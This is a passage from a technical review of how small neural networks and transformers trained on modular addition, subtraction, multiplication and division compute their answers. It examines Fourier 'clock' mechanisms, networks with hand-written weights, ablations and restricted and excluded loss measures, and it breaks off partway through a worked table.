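- The split of work between attention and neurons. The three heads above need no neurons. At the other extreme, one head can copy a and another can copy b, which leaves all the multiplying to the neurons. A builder can also treat some frequencies one way and some the other.
- Unused dimensions. Each frequency takes four coordinates in the three-head construction, so five frequencies and the "=" symbol take 21 of the transformer's 128. The builder can put anything in the rest, provided that no later weight reads it.

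The directions in which the circles lie are arbitrary too. Rotating the whole 128-dimensional space, and every weight matrix with it, changes the numbers in the matrices without changing the computation. Training does not determine the directions either. In *Four algorithms in one tiny brain* (2026), the independent author Nikolay Yudin trained the same network from five random starting points and found the same shapes each time, in different orientations.

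A fair comparison between a hand-built network and a trained one has to ignore differences in orientation, since they are no evidence of different mechanisms. However, if the two networks split the multiplication differently between attention and neurons, they do multiply in different ways.

### Published constructions

Most of the explicit weights published for modular addition, including Gromov's, are for networks without attention. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) credits Doshi and colleagues (2024) with extending an explicit construction to modular multiplication and to sums of more than two numbers. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) gives a construction for adding n numbers with a single hidden layer, for which 2^(2n−1) neurons per frequency are enough. With (p−1)/2 frequencies, that comes to 448 neurons for two numbers and p = 113. The paper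 also studies transformers, but it trains them rather than writing their weights by hand.

*Partial Answer of How Transformers Learn Automata* (2025) sketches a transformer for modular addition. The embedding turns numbers into waves, attention multiplies the waves frequency by frequency, and the output layer applies the inverse Fourier transform. The multiplication is the difficult step because a standard attention head outputs a weighted average of its values. A builder still has to choose scores and values that make the average contain a product, then remove the other terms.

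The most complete example of hand-written transformer weights is Yudin's, for modular division. Yudin traces hand-built transformers for such tasks back to Nanda and colleagues, although Nanda and colleagues replaced only parts of a trained network.

### A hand-built transformer for division

In the 2026 blog post *Inside the grokked manifold of mod-97 division*, Yudin trained a transformer to divide modulo 97 and then wrote weights for the same architecture by hand. Dividing a by b modulo 97 means finding the c for which b × c leaves remainder a when divided by 97. The architecture has two layers, a width of 384 and twelve heads per layer. The trained network learned from half of the pairs and reached about 99.9% accuracy on the others.

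Division modulo a prime p becomes subtraction if each nonzero remainder is replaced by its discrete logarithm. The powers of a suitable number g give every remainder except 0, and the discrete logarithm of x is the exponent that gives x. With p = 7 and g = 3, the powers from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so the logarithm of 5 is 5 and the logarithm of 4 is 4. Dividing 5 by 4 means subtracting their logarithms, which gives 1, the logarithm of 3. This is correct because 4 × 3 = 12 leaves remainder 5. Modulo 97, the logarithms run from 0 to 95 and are subtracted modulo 96.

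Trained networks can learn this relabelling. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a transformer with the architecture of Nanda and colleagues to multiply modulo 113. The Fourier transform of the embedding had no peaks when the numbers were in their usual order, but it had four, at frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56, when they were ordered by their logarithms. In that ordering, 496 of the 512 neurons were each tuned to a single frequency.

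Yudin found circles in the same order in his division network. They appeared in the output weights, in the neurons and in the hidden state from which the network reads its answer. His hand-built version has four steps, with l_x for the logarithm of x and K for the frequency multiplied by 2π/96:

1. The embedding stores cos(K l_x) and sin(K l_x) for each number x.
2. Attention copies these values from a and b to the final position, with a fixed pattern.
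3. The neurons multiply them to form cos(K(l_a − l_b)).
4. The output weights compare the result with the stored angle of each candidate c.

Yudin's statement of the recipe is slightly incomplete because it gives only the cosine of the difference. The cosine is the same for l and −l, so it can't distinguish an answer from its inverse, and the weights must also supply the sine. He also adds a second frequency to separate candidates that the main frequency leaves close together.

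The multiplication in step 3 is easier here than in a ReLU network because two of Yudin's neurons can compute a product exactly. Yudin uses SwiGLU neurons, each of which takes two weighted sums of its inputs, x and y, and outputs SiLU(x) × y, where SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Since SiLU(x) − SiLU(−x) = x, the outputs of a neuron with sums x and y and a neuron with sums −x and −y add up to exactly xy.

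The hand-built network answers all 9,216 pairs of nonzero numbers correctly, without training. Yudin published the weights in *manifold features*, a public code repository, with a script that checks every pair in under a minute on an ordinary computer. He writes in *Four algorithms in one tiny brain* that addition needs the same construction with the numbers in their natural order, but that he did not write out that version.

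### Whether a wrong explanation would have failed

The hand-built network can score 100% even if Yudin is wrong about which parts of the trained network share the circles, which frequencies matter or how the neurons multiply. The perfect score is therefore not strong evidence about the trained network, although Yudin calls it a "falsifiability anchor" and argues that the script would not have printed 100% if he had been wrong about any of these.

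Yudin's two networks show that the circles need not appear in the same parts of every network. In the trained network, the embedding never developed a circle and looked like noise in the relevant frequencies throughout training. In the hand-built network, the circle starts in the embedding, and the script still prints 100%.

One can defend the reconstruction on this point, because the trained network may do in two steps what the hand-built one does in one. The trained embedding gives each of about a hundred symbols its own vector in 384 dimensions, so even if those vectors were random, the next matrix could turn them into any table of sines and cosines. Yudin found a partial circle when he combined the embedding with the attention value matrix. This reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from his measurements of the trained weights, not from the score.

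The frequencies are no more constrained. Yudin's main frequency, 11, works because it shares no factor with 96. The same is true of fifteen other frequencies below 48, and each of them also gives the correct answer the highest logit on every pair. He could therefore have misread the frequency as 13 and built a different network with the same score.

A builder could instead have the neurons compute squares and get the product from the identity xy = ¼(x+y)² − ¼(x−y)². SwiGLU neurons can also compute squares exactly, so the products and all the answers would be the same. The script does not depend on whether the trained neurons multiply directly, compute squares or do something less tidy.

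A failure would have been more informative. If the recipe had contained a wrong sign or lacked a sine, the network would have given wrong answers, and Yudin would have known that he did not yet have a working algorithm. The test can therefore rule out an explanation that does not solve the task. But when the trained network is already accurate, the dispute is between explanations that all solve it, and the test can't distinguish between them.

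Papailiopoulos is more careful about what hand-written weights establish. He runs a public contest for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers, which is ordinary addition with carrying, not modular addition. He lists hand-coded and trained networks separately and describes the hand-coded ones as a "constructive proof" that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would find those weights. The smallest hand-coded entry has 10 parameters and the smallest trained one has 62. Both score 100% on the test, but that doesn't show that the trained network works the same way as the hand-coded one.

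In *Four algorithms in one tiny brain*, Yudin writes that the strongest claim interpretability can make about a mechanism is a model built from understanding alone that "does the same thing". His division network does the same thing as the trained one only in that it gives the same answers. Zhong and colleagues found that trained networks can start from the same circular embeddings and reach the right sums without multiplying the two inputs, using only an absolute value. A hand-built network that multiplies the inputs could get every answer right and still be a wrong account of such a network.

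### Rotating the trained network's hidden state

Yudin recognised that the trained network might not use the circles he had found, so he tested this separately. He changed the network's hidden state at the final position, just before the output weights, and recorded the resulting answer. These experiments used the trained weights, so they provide much more direct evidence about the trained network than the reconstruction does.

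The most informative test rotates the hidden state. If the network stores the logarithm of its answer as an angle, turning the hidden state by 2πkΔ/96 in the plane of each frequency k should raise that logarithm by Δ. Yudin tried every shift from 1 to 48 in both directions, and the network gave the predicted answer 96.7% of the time on average over five training runs, compared with about 1% for guessing. The rotation would not have changed the answer if the output weights didn't use the circles, and there would be no reason to expect the predicted answer if the network stored its answer in some other form.

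He also replaced the hidden state with the average of all hidden states for a chosen answer, and the network gave that answer every time. This success rate is higher than 96.7%, but it was close to mathematically certain. If the output weights give answer t the highest logit for each of several hidden states, they also do so for the average, because the logits are a linear function of the hidden state apart from a rescaling that does not affect their order. The experiment would therefore have succeeded even if the network contained no circles.

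Yudin compared the rotation with a common steering method, which adds a scaled copy of the difference between two answers' hidden states. The steering method worked about half the time on average and mostly for small shifts, which is consistent with a curved arrangement of answers. However, in his later four-task network he added the exact difference between the average states of the old and new answers, and this succeeded at least 97% of the time on every task, including picking the larger of two numbers, for which he found no circle. A high success rate at changing answers is therefore not specific to the Fourier explanation. The rotation is better evidence because the explanation determines the size of the turn for each shift, and a wrong frequency would give wrong answers.

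The rotation happens after the network finishes dividing, so it tests only how the output weights read the result. A network would respond the same way whether it formed the angle by multiplying in attention, squaring in its neurons or looking up a stored table.

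## Keeping and removing frequencies in the trained network

If the trained transformer uses the Fourier algorithm, it should still add correctly when its logits contain only the key frequencies and fail when those frequencies are removed. Nanda and colleagues tested this with two measures, restricted loss and excluded loss. Both use the trained network's own logits, so unlike the accuracy of a hand-built network, they can provide evidence against an explanation of how the trained network works.

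### Choosing the key frequencies

Both measures need a list of key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from W_L, the map from neurons to logits. Each neuron has 113 output weights in W_L, one per candidate c. They took the discrete Fourier transform of these weights over c, then combined each frequency's coefficients across all 512 neurons to measure its size. In the main network, only frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 had a sizeable total. The ten waves at these frequencies, a sine and a cosine for each, reproduce W_L with an error below 0.55% of its overall size.

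The method has no numerical cut-off for choosing frequencies and simply takes those with "nontrivial coefficients". This matters little because the gap between large and small coefficients is so wide. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, repeated the analysis on saved weights from what is evidently the same network. He looked for the frequency that accounts for most of the variation in each neuron's activation and found the same five frequencies.

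### The two measures

Nanda and colleagues took the two-dimensional Fourier transform of each candidate's logit, which writes the logit as a weighted sum of 12,769 products. Each key frequency k has four of these products, cos(w_k a) or sin(w_k a) multiplied by cos(w_k b) or sin(w_k b), so five key frequencies have 20. Adding and subtracting a frequency's four products gives cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)).

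- For restricted loss, Nanda and colleagues set every term to zero except the constant and these 20 products, then compute the loss. They do not state which pairs they use, but they compare the result with the test loss.
- For excluded loss, they remove only the key frequencies, keep everything else and compute the loss on the training pairs.

Excluded loss uses training pairs because the network can answer those correctly either by applying a rule or from memory. Nanda and colleagues expected memorised answers to be spread over the whole Fourier transform, so that deleting a few terms would barely affect them. The 20 products also make up the waves in a−b, so keeping or removing them can't distinguish Clock from Pizza.

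### Results in five trained networks

When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, the main network's test loss fell from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸. This left 40 terms, presumably the 20 products plus the waves in a alone and b alone at the same frequencies. Removing any single key frequency raised the loss considerably, but removing any of the other 51 did no harm. Removing the ten key directions of W_L from the neuron activations raised the loss to 5.27.

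Four more runs, which differed only in their random starting point, gave similar results:

| Run | Key frequencies | Test loss | Only key frequencies kept | Key frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.5 |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 11 |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.7 |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.8 |

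Uniform guessing gives a loss of 4.73, so without their key frequencies all four networks do worse than guessing.

Balcells made a stricter cut, keeping only the ten waves cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) and so excluding the waves in a−b. The loss over all 12,769 pairs fell from 2.02 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.05 × 10⁻⁹. This is hard to reconcile with the result of Nanda and colleagues, whose nearly equivalent cut in the neurons lowered the loss only to 5.5 × 10⁻⁸. It is therefore more certain that the loss falls than how far it falls.

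### What other networks would score

The 45-neuron network with hand-written weights is an ideal case for comparison. After scaling, its logits are exactly 6.75 times the sum of the five cosines. Restricting the logits to the key frequencies therefore leaves them unchanged, and the restricted loss equals the ordinary loss of 2.6 × 10⁻⁷. Excluding the key frequencies makes all the logits equal, so the excluded loss is ln 113, or 4.73.

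The measures can also be calculated for a hypothetical network that stores a table of answers instead of using the Fourier algorithm. Suppose it gives the right candidate a logit of 20 and every other candidate 0. The table could cover all pairs, or only the 30% in the training set, with all candidates getting equal logits on the remaining pairs. The losses given below for both tables are new calculations, and those for the smaller table assume that the training pairs are spread evenly over the 113 sums.

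| Network | Ordinary loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built Fourier network | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.73 |
| Table of all answers | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Table of training answers | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ on training pairs, 4.73 on the rest | 4.2 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Trained transformer, run 1 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.5 |

The trained transformer's two losses clearly follow the same pattern as the Fourier network's. A lookup table would have given the opposite pattern, so the losses are good evidence that the transformer does not use one.

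Accuracy after restriction is much weaker evidence than loss. With only the five key frequencies left, both tables would still rank the right answer first on every pair. Any sum of cos(w_k(a+b−c)) with positive weights peaks at the right answer, and restricting a table of correct answers leaves such a sum. The difference appears in the loss because the peak is very low. Nanda and colleagues also plotted restricted accuracy during training and took its early rise to show that the network generalises before it removes the noise. On its own, that rise could also come from memorised answers.

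The trained network differs from the ideal one because its logits contain more than the five cosines. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) split the logits of transformers trained to add modulo 97 into key frequencies, other frequencies and residuals (what remains after subtracting all the frequencies), and measured each part separately. The other frequencies alone gave a loss of 4.576, which is almost exactly chance (ln 97 is 4.575). The residuals alone gave 5.385, so they are what makes a network without its key frequencies worse than chance.

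When the logits carry no information about the right answer, the expected loss is lowest if they are all equal. For p = 113, random leftovers with a standard deviation of about 2 would be enough to raise the loss to 6.5, as in run 1. When the key frequencies are present, the same leftovers reduce the right answer's lead on some pairs. Those pairs account for most of the mean loss, so removing the leftovers lowers it.

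### Removing one frequency at a time

The builder copied the hand-built network's key frequencies from the trained network, so finding the same frequencies in both doesn't confirm a prediction. The builder did not copy how much each frequency matters, so comparing that between the two networks can serve as a test.

Balcells measured it in the trained network by dropping the contribution of all neurons tuned to one frequency. For the hand-built network the loss follows from the formula for its logits, with one cosine missing:

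| Frequency removed | Loss of the hand-built network | Loss of the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.00018 | 0.00020 |
| 35 | 0.00020 | 0.00046 |
| 41 | 0.0025 | 0.0019 |
| 42 | 0.0012 | 0.0052 |
| 52 | 0.012 | 0.024 |

The predictions are within a factor of five, although the losses range over a factor of more than 100. Frequency 52 matters most in both networks because only its cosine is negative for a candidate that is off by 16. The other four cosines are positive and sum to 3.24 out of a possible 4. The hand-built network weights all frequencies equally, but in the trained network 42 and 52 are stronger than the others, which probably explains why the predictions for these two are too low.

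The prediction would have been wrong if, for example, the trained network had used different frequencies for different pairs. Removing one frequency would then have ruined some answers completely and raised the mean loss far more. The agreement supports the claim that the logits are close to a sum of five cosines of similar size. It doesn't show how the network computes the logits, because the prediction depends only on their values.

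### Improvement that any network would show

Part of the improvement in restricted loss is mathematically certain, so the lower loss alone does not show that the network computes the cosines and that everything else is noise. The following derivation is new.

For each possible sum there are 113 pairs (a, b), all with the same right answer. Replacing each pair's logits with the average over its group never raises the mean loss over the full grid of pairs, whatever the network does internally. This is because cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so the loss at the average is never greater than the average of the losses. For example, if there are two candidates and the right one leads by 4 on one pair and by 0 on another, the losses are 0.018 and 0.693, with a mean of 0.356. After averaging, the right answer leads by 2 on both pairs and the loss is 0.127.

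In the Fourier transform, this averaging keeps the constant and the 112 waves in a+b and deletes the other 12,656 terms, including all waves in a−b. Balcells's cut does the same and then removes 51 of the 56 frequencies, leaving only the key ones. The argument does not cover this second step, which can greatly increase the loss, for example from 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.1 in the table of all answers.

The guarantee also applies only to the mean over all pairs. On unseen pairs, averaging can make the network look better than it is, because it mixes in logits from training pairs. A network that stores only its training answers has a loss of 4.73 on unseen pairs. Averaging puts the right answer's logit about 6 above the others on every pair, so the loss falls to about 0.25 and accuracy reaches 100%, even though the network has no rule for addition. Nanda and colleagues compute their transform over all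 pairs, so their restricted loss mixes training and unseen pairs in the same way.

In Furuta and colleagues' addition results, removing the residuals halved the loss, from 1.008 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.989 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the non-key frequencies as well barely changed it, to 4.985 × 10⁻⁸. If the paper's frequency components are the waves in a+b, removing the residuals can't raise the mean loss over the full grid, so the informative result is that removing the non-key frequencies did no harm.

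For the main network of Nanda and colleagues, even this result is less surprising than it seems, because W_L contains almost nothing but the five key frequencies. Averaging the logits over all triples (a, b, c) with the same value of a+b−c also can't raise the loss, since the loss doesn't change when all candidate answers and the right answer shift by the same amount. This averaging adds no frequency in c that W_L lacks, so only waves in a+b−c at the key frequencies remain. Any network with such a W_L would therefore do at least as well, on average over the full grid, with those waves alone.

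The same reasoning explains the poor results without the key frequencies. If W_L contains only those frequencies, deleting their waves in a+b from the logits and then averaging over triples gives every candidate the same logit. The loss is then ln 113 ≈ 4.73. Averaging can't raise the loss, so the loss before averaging was at least that high.

Low restricted loss and high excluded loss thus nearly follow from the sparse W_L, so they add little independent evidence. They aren't guaranteed, because W_L has a small remainder, the path around the neurons also contributes to the logits, and the published measurements don't all cover the full grid. An accurate network has only five frequencies in W_L, and unlike the two losses, this result could easily have been different.

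### Subtraction

Keeping only the key frequencies sometimes raises the loss. When Furuta and colleagues did this to transformers trained to compute a−b modulo 97, the loss rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.714. In principle, the Fourier algorithm handles subtraction as easily as addition, because the embedding can store the waves of −b in place of those of b. They conclude that the subtraction networks depend to some degree on all frequencies and even on the residuals.

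Their figures show that the residuals matter most. The loss was 0.558 without the residuals, even though every frequency was still there, but only 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ without the non-key frequencies.

This result is puzzling because the convexity argument also applies to subtraction. Averaging over pairs with the same difference keeps all the waves in a−b and can't raise the mean loss over the full grid. After this averaging, the loss on the 30% of pairs used for training could be 0.558 only if the original loss on unseen pairs was at least 0.24. So either the networks were badly wrong on some unseen pairs, or Furuta and colleagues didn't keep exactly the waves in a−b. If they also kept waves in a+b, for instance, the residuals may have contained terms that normally cancel those waves.

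Until this is settled, the subtraction result is not good evidence that these networks use a different algorithm. It shows that removing terms from the Fourier transform can seriously damage an accurate network, and that the outcome depends on exactly which terms are kept.

### The measures during training

Nanda and colleagues mainly used the two losses to follow the main network through its three phases of training:

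- Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400. Training loss and excluded loss fall together, while test loss and restricted loss stay high. The network is fitting its training pairs without the key frequencies.
- Circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400. Excluded loss rises although training loss stays flat, so the network increasingly relies on the key frequencies for pairs it could already answer. Restricted loss begins to fall, but test loss does not.
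- Cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. Excluded loss levels off, restricted loss continues to fall, and test loss drops suddenly. The sum of the squared weights also falls sharply.

In the other four runs memorisation also ended at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases began and ended at different times.

The measures use frequencies identified in the finished network, so they could not have predicted which ones it would use. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that does not need to know these frequencies in advance. It removes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the highest excluded loss, and it gave broadly similar curves.

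The steady rise in excluded loss over the 8,000 epochs before test loss dropped is good evidence that the network changed gradually. If it had switched to the key frequencies only when test loss dropped, excluded loss would have stayed close to training loss until about epoch 9,400. The early fall in restricted loss is weaker evidence, because the restricted logits for unseen pairs depend partly on the training pairs.

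### Comparison with random frequencies

A network might also lose accuracy because removing any five frequencies, key or not, would disrupt it. Nanda and colleagues largely ruled this out for the main transformer by removing each of the 56 frequencies one at a time and finding that only the key ones mattered. They did not test removing random sets of five.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, included this control in a study of how the training method affects the number of neurons a network uses. Their networks have two hidden layers of 256 neurons and no attention. The modulus is 31, so there are only 15 frequencies. They ranked the frequencies by their strength in the first-layer weights, then kept or removed some of them in those weights and measured accuracy on unseen pairs. For comparison, they did the same with random sets of frequencies of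 the same size, with 20 draws per network. The results for their standard training method, averaged over five networks, were as follows.

| Number of frequencies | Keep strongest | Keep random | Remove strongest | Remove random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57% | 21% | 44% | 83% |
| 8 | 97% | 58% | 6% | 44% |
| 12 | 100% | 90% | 2% | 13% |

The strongest frequencies mattered more than random ones in every network, for every set size from 2 to 14. The two would have given similar results if a frequency's strength in the weights were unrelated to its use by the network. Twelve random frequencies out of 15 were enough for 90% accuracy, so a high score can be misleading without a random baseline.

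A second version of the network, trained so that every neuron received an equally strong learning signal, depended less on its strongest frequencies. Keeping only the eight strongest gave 86% accuracy, compared with 64% for eight random ones. Sager and colleagues still conclude that both versions use the same Fourier algorithm, so the number of frequencies a network needs does not reliably show which algorithm it uses.

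### Choosing the right order of the numbers

Furuta and colleagues found that transformers trained to multiply modulo 97 use all frequencies about equally, mostly as cosines. This leaves no key frequencies to keep, and restricting the logits to any five would presumably ruin the answers. The network could still be using the Fourier algorithm, because a Fourier transform depends on the order of the numbers, and the wrong order can hide a simple pattern.

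In Nguyen's network for multiplication modulo 113, four frequencies stand out in the embedding when the numbers are ordered by their discrete logarithms. He measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when one dominates. It was 0.07 in the ordinary order and 0.58 in the new one. He found the same kind of pattern for ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. For p = 113, about 80% of networks trained from different random starting points showed it.

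Such a network should produce the flat spectrum seen in the ordinary order. The cosine and sine of any one frequency in the logarithmic order have exactly the same combined strength at all 56 frequencies in the ordinary order, which follows from a classical result in number theory about Gauss sums. The logarithmic order may also explain the preference for cosines. Changing x to −x shifts its logarithm by half the full cycle, so a wave with an even frequency has the same value at x and −x and contains only cosines in the ordinary order. Three of Nguyen's four key frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56) are even.

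The new order still has to pass the tests that Nanda and colleagues applied to addition. Nguyen reports how strong the frequencies are in the embedding and the neurons, but not the loss after keeping or removing them.

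## Replacing parts of the trained transformer with formulas

To compute restricted and excluded loss, Nanda and colleagues only deleted terms from the network's own logits. They also replaced the logits, neurons and attention weights with formulas, one part at a time, and measured the loss again.

| Part of the network | What took its place | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Logits | A fitted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
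| Map from neurons to logits | Its ten key directions only | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Map from neurons to logits | Everything except those ten directions | 5.27 |
| 433 of the 512 neurons | Fitted polynomials in sines and cosines | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Neurons | Only their waves in a+b at the key frequencies | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Softmax in the attention heads | A straight line | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ |

### The logits and the map that produces them

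The first formula is a weighted sum of cos(w_k(a+b−c)) over the five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues fitted its five weights to all 1.4 million logits (113 candidates for each of 12,769 pairs), and the sum explained 95% of their variance. Some other ways of adding would have given a much lower figure. A stored table of answers spreads its logits equally over all 56 frequencies, so five cosines would explain only about 9%. Logits of the pure Pizza form, in which each cosine is multiplied by |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|, would give 8/π², or 81%. (Both figures are new calculations.)

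The drop in loss is less informative because, as with restricted loss, the sparse W_L makes it nearly certain that the mean loss over the full grid will not rise.

Nanda and colleagues then looked at what W_L reads from the neurons. Each of its ten key directions is a weighted sum of the 512 neuron outputs. For the direction that feeds cos(w₁₄c), that sum is close to

44.6 cos(w₁₄a)cos(w₁₄b) − 43.6 sin(w₁₄a)sin(w₁₄b).

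If the two coefficients were equal, this would be a pure wave in a+b. They differ slightly, so it is the sum of a wave in a+b of size 44.1 and a wave in a−b of size 0.5. The largest mismatch in this network is at frequency 52, where the sizes are 63.0 and 2.5. Unlike a list of frequencies, this measurement separates the two waves. A single wave in a+b explained 93% to 98% of the variance in each direction, and 93% to 99% in the four other runs.

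### The neurons

Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron's output with a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of one key frequency. The polynomial includes a constant, waves in a alone and b alone, and products of the two. For 433 neurons, it explained more than 85% of the variance. Replacing all 433 neurons' outputs with their polynomials at once raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. This small rise is meaningful because the loss is sensitive to changes that don't affect accuracy. Setting the path around the neurons to zero also left accuracy unchanged, but nearly quadrupled the loss to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷.

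However, almost any ReLU neuron with single-frequency input would be close to such a polynomial. Suppose a neuron applies ReLU to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where w is short for w_k, and no earlier part of the network has multiplied anything. By a new calculation, waves in a alone and b alone account for 74% of the variance in its output, and the waves in a+b and a−b account for 11% each, so the polynomial explains 96%. We therefore can't tell from a close fit whether the products came from attention or from ReLU, or how ReLU makes them.

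The replacement also left out 79 neurons, 15% of the total. These neurons kept running during the test, and they may mix several frequencies or correct errors made by the others. Each of the 433 polynomials has at least nine coefficients, about 3,900 in total, all fitted to the neuron outputs they replace. With 12,769 values per neuron there is little risk of overfitting, but the fit doesn't provide the weights someone would need to produce these coefficients when building the network by hand.

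In a stricter version, Nanda and colleagues kept only the parts of the neurons' outputs that are waves in a+b at the key frequencies. This discards 89% of the variance in a neuron like the one above, yet the loss fell to 5.54 × 10⁻⁸. Because the logits are nearly a linear function of the neuron outputs, this restriction is almost equivalent to restricting the logits directly and adds little new evidence.

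### What the four attention heads do

Each head divides its attention between a and b. Nanda and colleagues found that the weight on a is close to

0.5 + γ[cos(w_k(a+θ)) − cos(w_k(b+θ))],

with one frequency k per head and fitted constants γ and θ. This explains 98% to 99% of the variance. The heads use frequencies 35, 42, 52 and 42.

The two heads at frequency 42 only amplify the inputs. Their attention weights vary in almost exactly opposite ways, and both heads average nearly the same vectors, the values v_a and v_b. If one head puts 0.5 + δ on a and the other puts 0.5 − δ on it, their outputs add up to v_a + v_b, because the products of δ and the values cancel. The values contain all five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small, so the network uses two heads to enlarge it.

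The other two heads do form products. Their values consist almost entirely of the same frequency as their attention weights, 35 for one and 52 for the other. Even so, a single such head doesn't produce a clean wave in a+b. With z_a again standing for cos(wa) + i sin(wa), the products in the head's output have the form

cos(wa)z_b + cos(wb)z_a = z_a z_b + cos(w(a−b)).

The first term on the right has the angle w(a+b), as the Fourier algorithm requires, and later weights have to remove the second.

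Attention therefore supplies products for only two of the five key frequencies. For frequencies 14, 41 and 42, it passes on little more than the sum of the two numbers' embeddings, so the neurons must do nearly all the multiplying.

Replacing softmax with a straight line turns each head's output into an exact sum of such products and simpler terms. The replacement lowered the loss by 12%, so the curve in softmax isn't needed. This result mainly concerns the heads at 35 and 52, because the curve already cancels in the amplifying pair.

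The heads are essential, since the loss rose to 24.3 when Nanda and colleagues set the heads' output to zero. The loss also rose, to 19.1, when they removed the path around the heads. At the "=" position, that path carries the same vector for every input, so it can only add a constant to each neuron's input. A hand-built copy of this network would need to include that constant.

### When the formula does better than the network

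Four of these replacements lowered the loss. This supports the view that the formulas capture the useful signal, since the parts of the computation they omit raise the loss on average. It also shows that the formulas are incomplete, because an exact substitute would have left the loss at 2.41 × 10⁻⁷, whereas the five cosines reduced it by about 80%. The formula explains why the right answer scores highest, but not most of the network's remaining loss.

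Someone could also easily get a low loss after replacement without knowing anything about the network. For example, they could replace the logits with a list of correct answers and bring the loss as close to zero as they liked.

Replacing a network's weights with formulas can make it much more accurate. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with one layer of 256 ReLU neurons and no attention to add modulo 97, some of them on partly wrong labels. With 30% of the labels wrong, accuracy on unseen pairs was 0.40%, which is below chance. Swaroop read off each neuron's strongest frequency and its phases, and replaced all the weights with waves that had those frequencies and phases and equal amplitudes. Accuracy rose to 95.8% with square waves as input weights and to 94.3% with cosines.

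The same procedure gave chance accuracy when Swaroop applied it to random weights, so the frequencies and phases did contain information about addition. Swaroop concludes that the network encodes the algorithm while it is still memorising. The weights plausibly do contain it, but the rebuilt network can't describe what the original computes, since the original gets nearly every unseen sum wrong. Part of the improvement comes from making all the waves equally strong. In networks that had only just memorised their training pairs, accuracy after replacement was 67% to 86% with equal strengths, but 37% to 63% with the learned strengths and constants.

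This kind of test can fail, which makes its successes more meaningful. Swaroop's trained networks with tanh neurons reached 99.6% accuracy, but the version with square-wave inputs scored 0.8%. The output phases in these networks followed the usual rule only up to a half turn, so their algorithm evidently differs somewhat.

### How ReLU neurons produce the wave in a+b

Nanda and colleagues described the inputs and outputs of the layer of neurons, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explain this step for a simpler transformer in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. They fixed every attention weight at ½, so the heads could not multiply, and trained the network to add modulo 59. It had 512 ReLU neurons and added every pair correctly. Zhong and colleagues had found the Pizza algorithm in networks of this kind.

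Yip and colleagues wrote each neuron's weights as waves with an amplitude and a phase. Leaving out the amplitude, a neuron with frequency k and phase φ has the input

½cos(wa + φ) + ½cos(wb + φ) = cos(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

and the output weight cos(wc + 2φ) to candidate c. For most neurons, one frequency explained more than 96% of the variance in the input and more than 98% in the output weights. The output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase.

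The factor cos(w(a−b)/2) is the same for every neuron with frequency k, so one can set it aside for now. If the phases cover the whole circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)).

To see why, write θ for w(a+b)/2 + φ. The output weight becomes cos(2θ − w(a+b−c)), which equals

cos 2θ cos(w(a+b−c)) + sin 2θ sin(w(a+b−c)).

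The ReLU part, max(cos θ, 0), is even in θ and sin 2θ is odd, so the second term integrates to zero. In the first term, cos θ cos 2θ integrates to ⅔ over the half circle where cos θ is positive.

If the factor set aside is negative, the ReLU input changes sign. This is the same as shifting every φ by half a turn, which shifts 2φ by a full turn and leaves the integral unchanged. The logits therefore contain the absolute value |cos(w(a−b)/2)|.

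The network has finitely many neurons, so it computes a sum instead of an integral. Yip and colleagues compare this to numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron corresponds to a rectangle whose height is the curve's value at the neuron's phase and whose width comes from the neuron's amplitude.

Five neurons are enough for a small example (new here). Take p = 7, k = 1, a = 5 and b = 4, with phases a fifth of a turn apart:

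| Phase | Input | After ReLU | Output weight to c = 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.562 | 0 | −0.223 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.496 | 0.496 | −0.393 | −0.195 |
| 144° | 0.869 | 0.869 | 0.858 | 0.746 |
| 216° | 0.040 | 0.040 | −0.996 | −0.040 |
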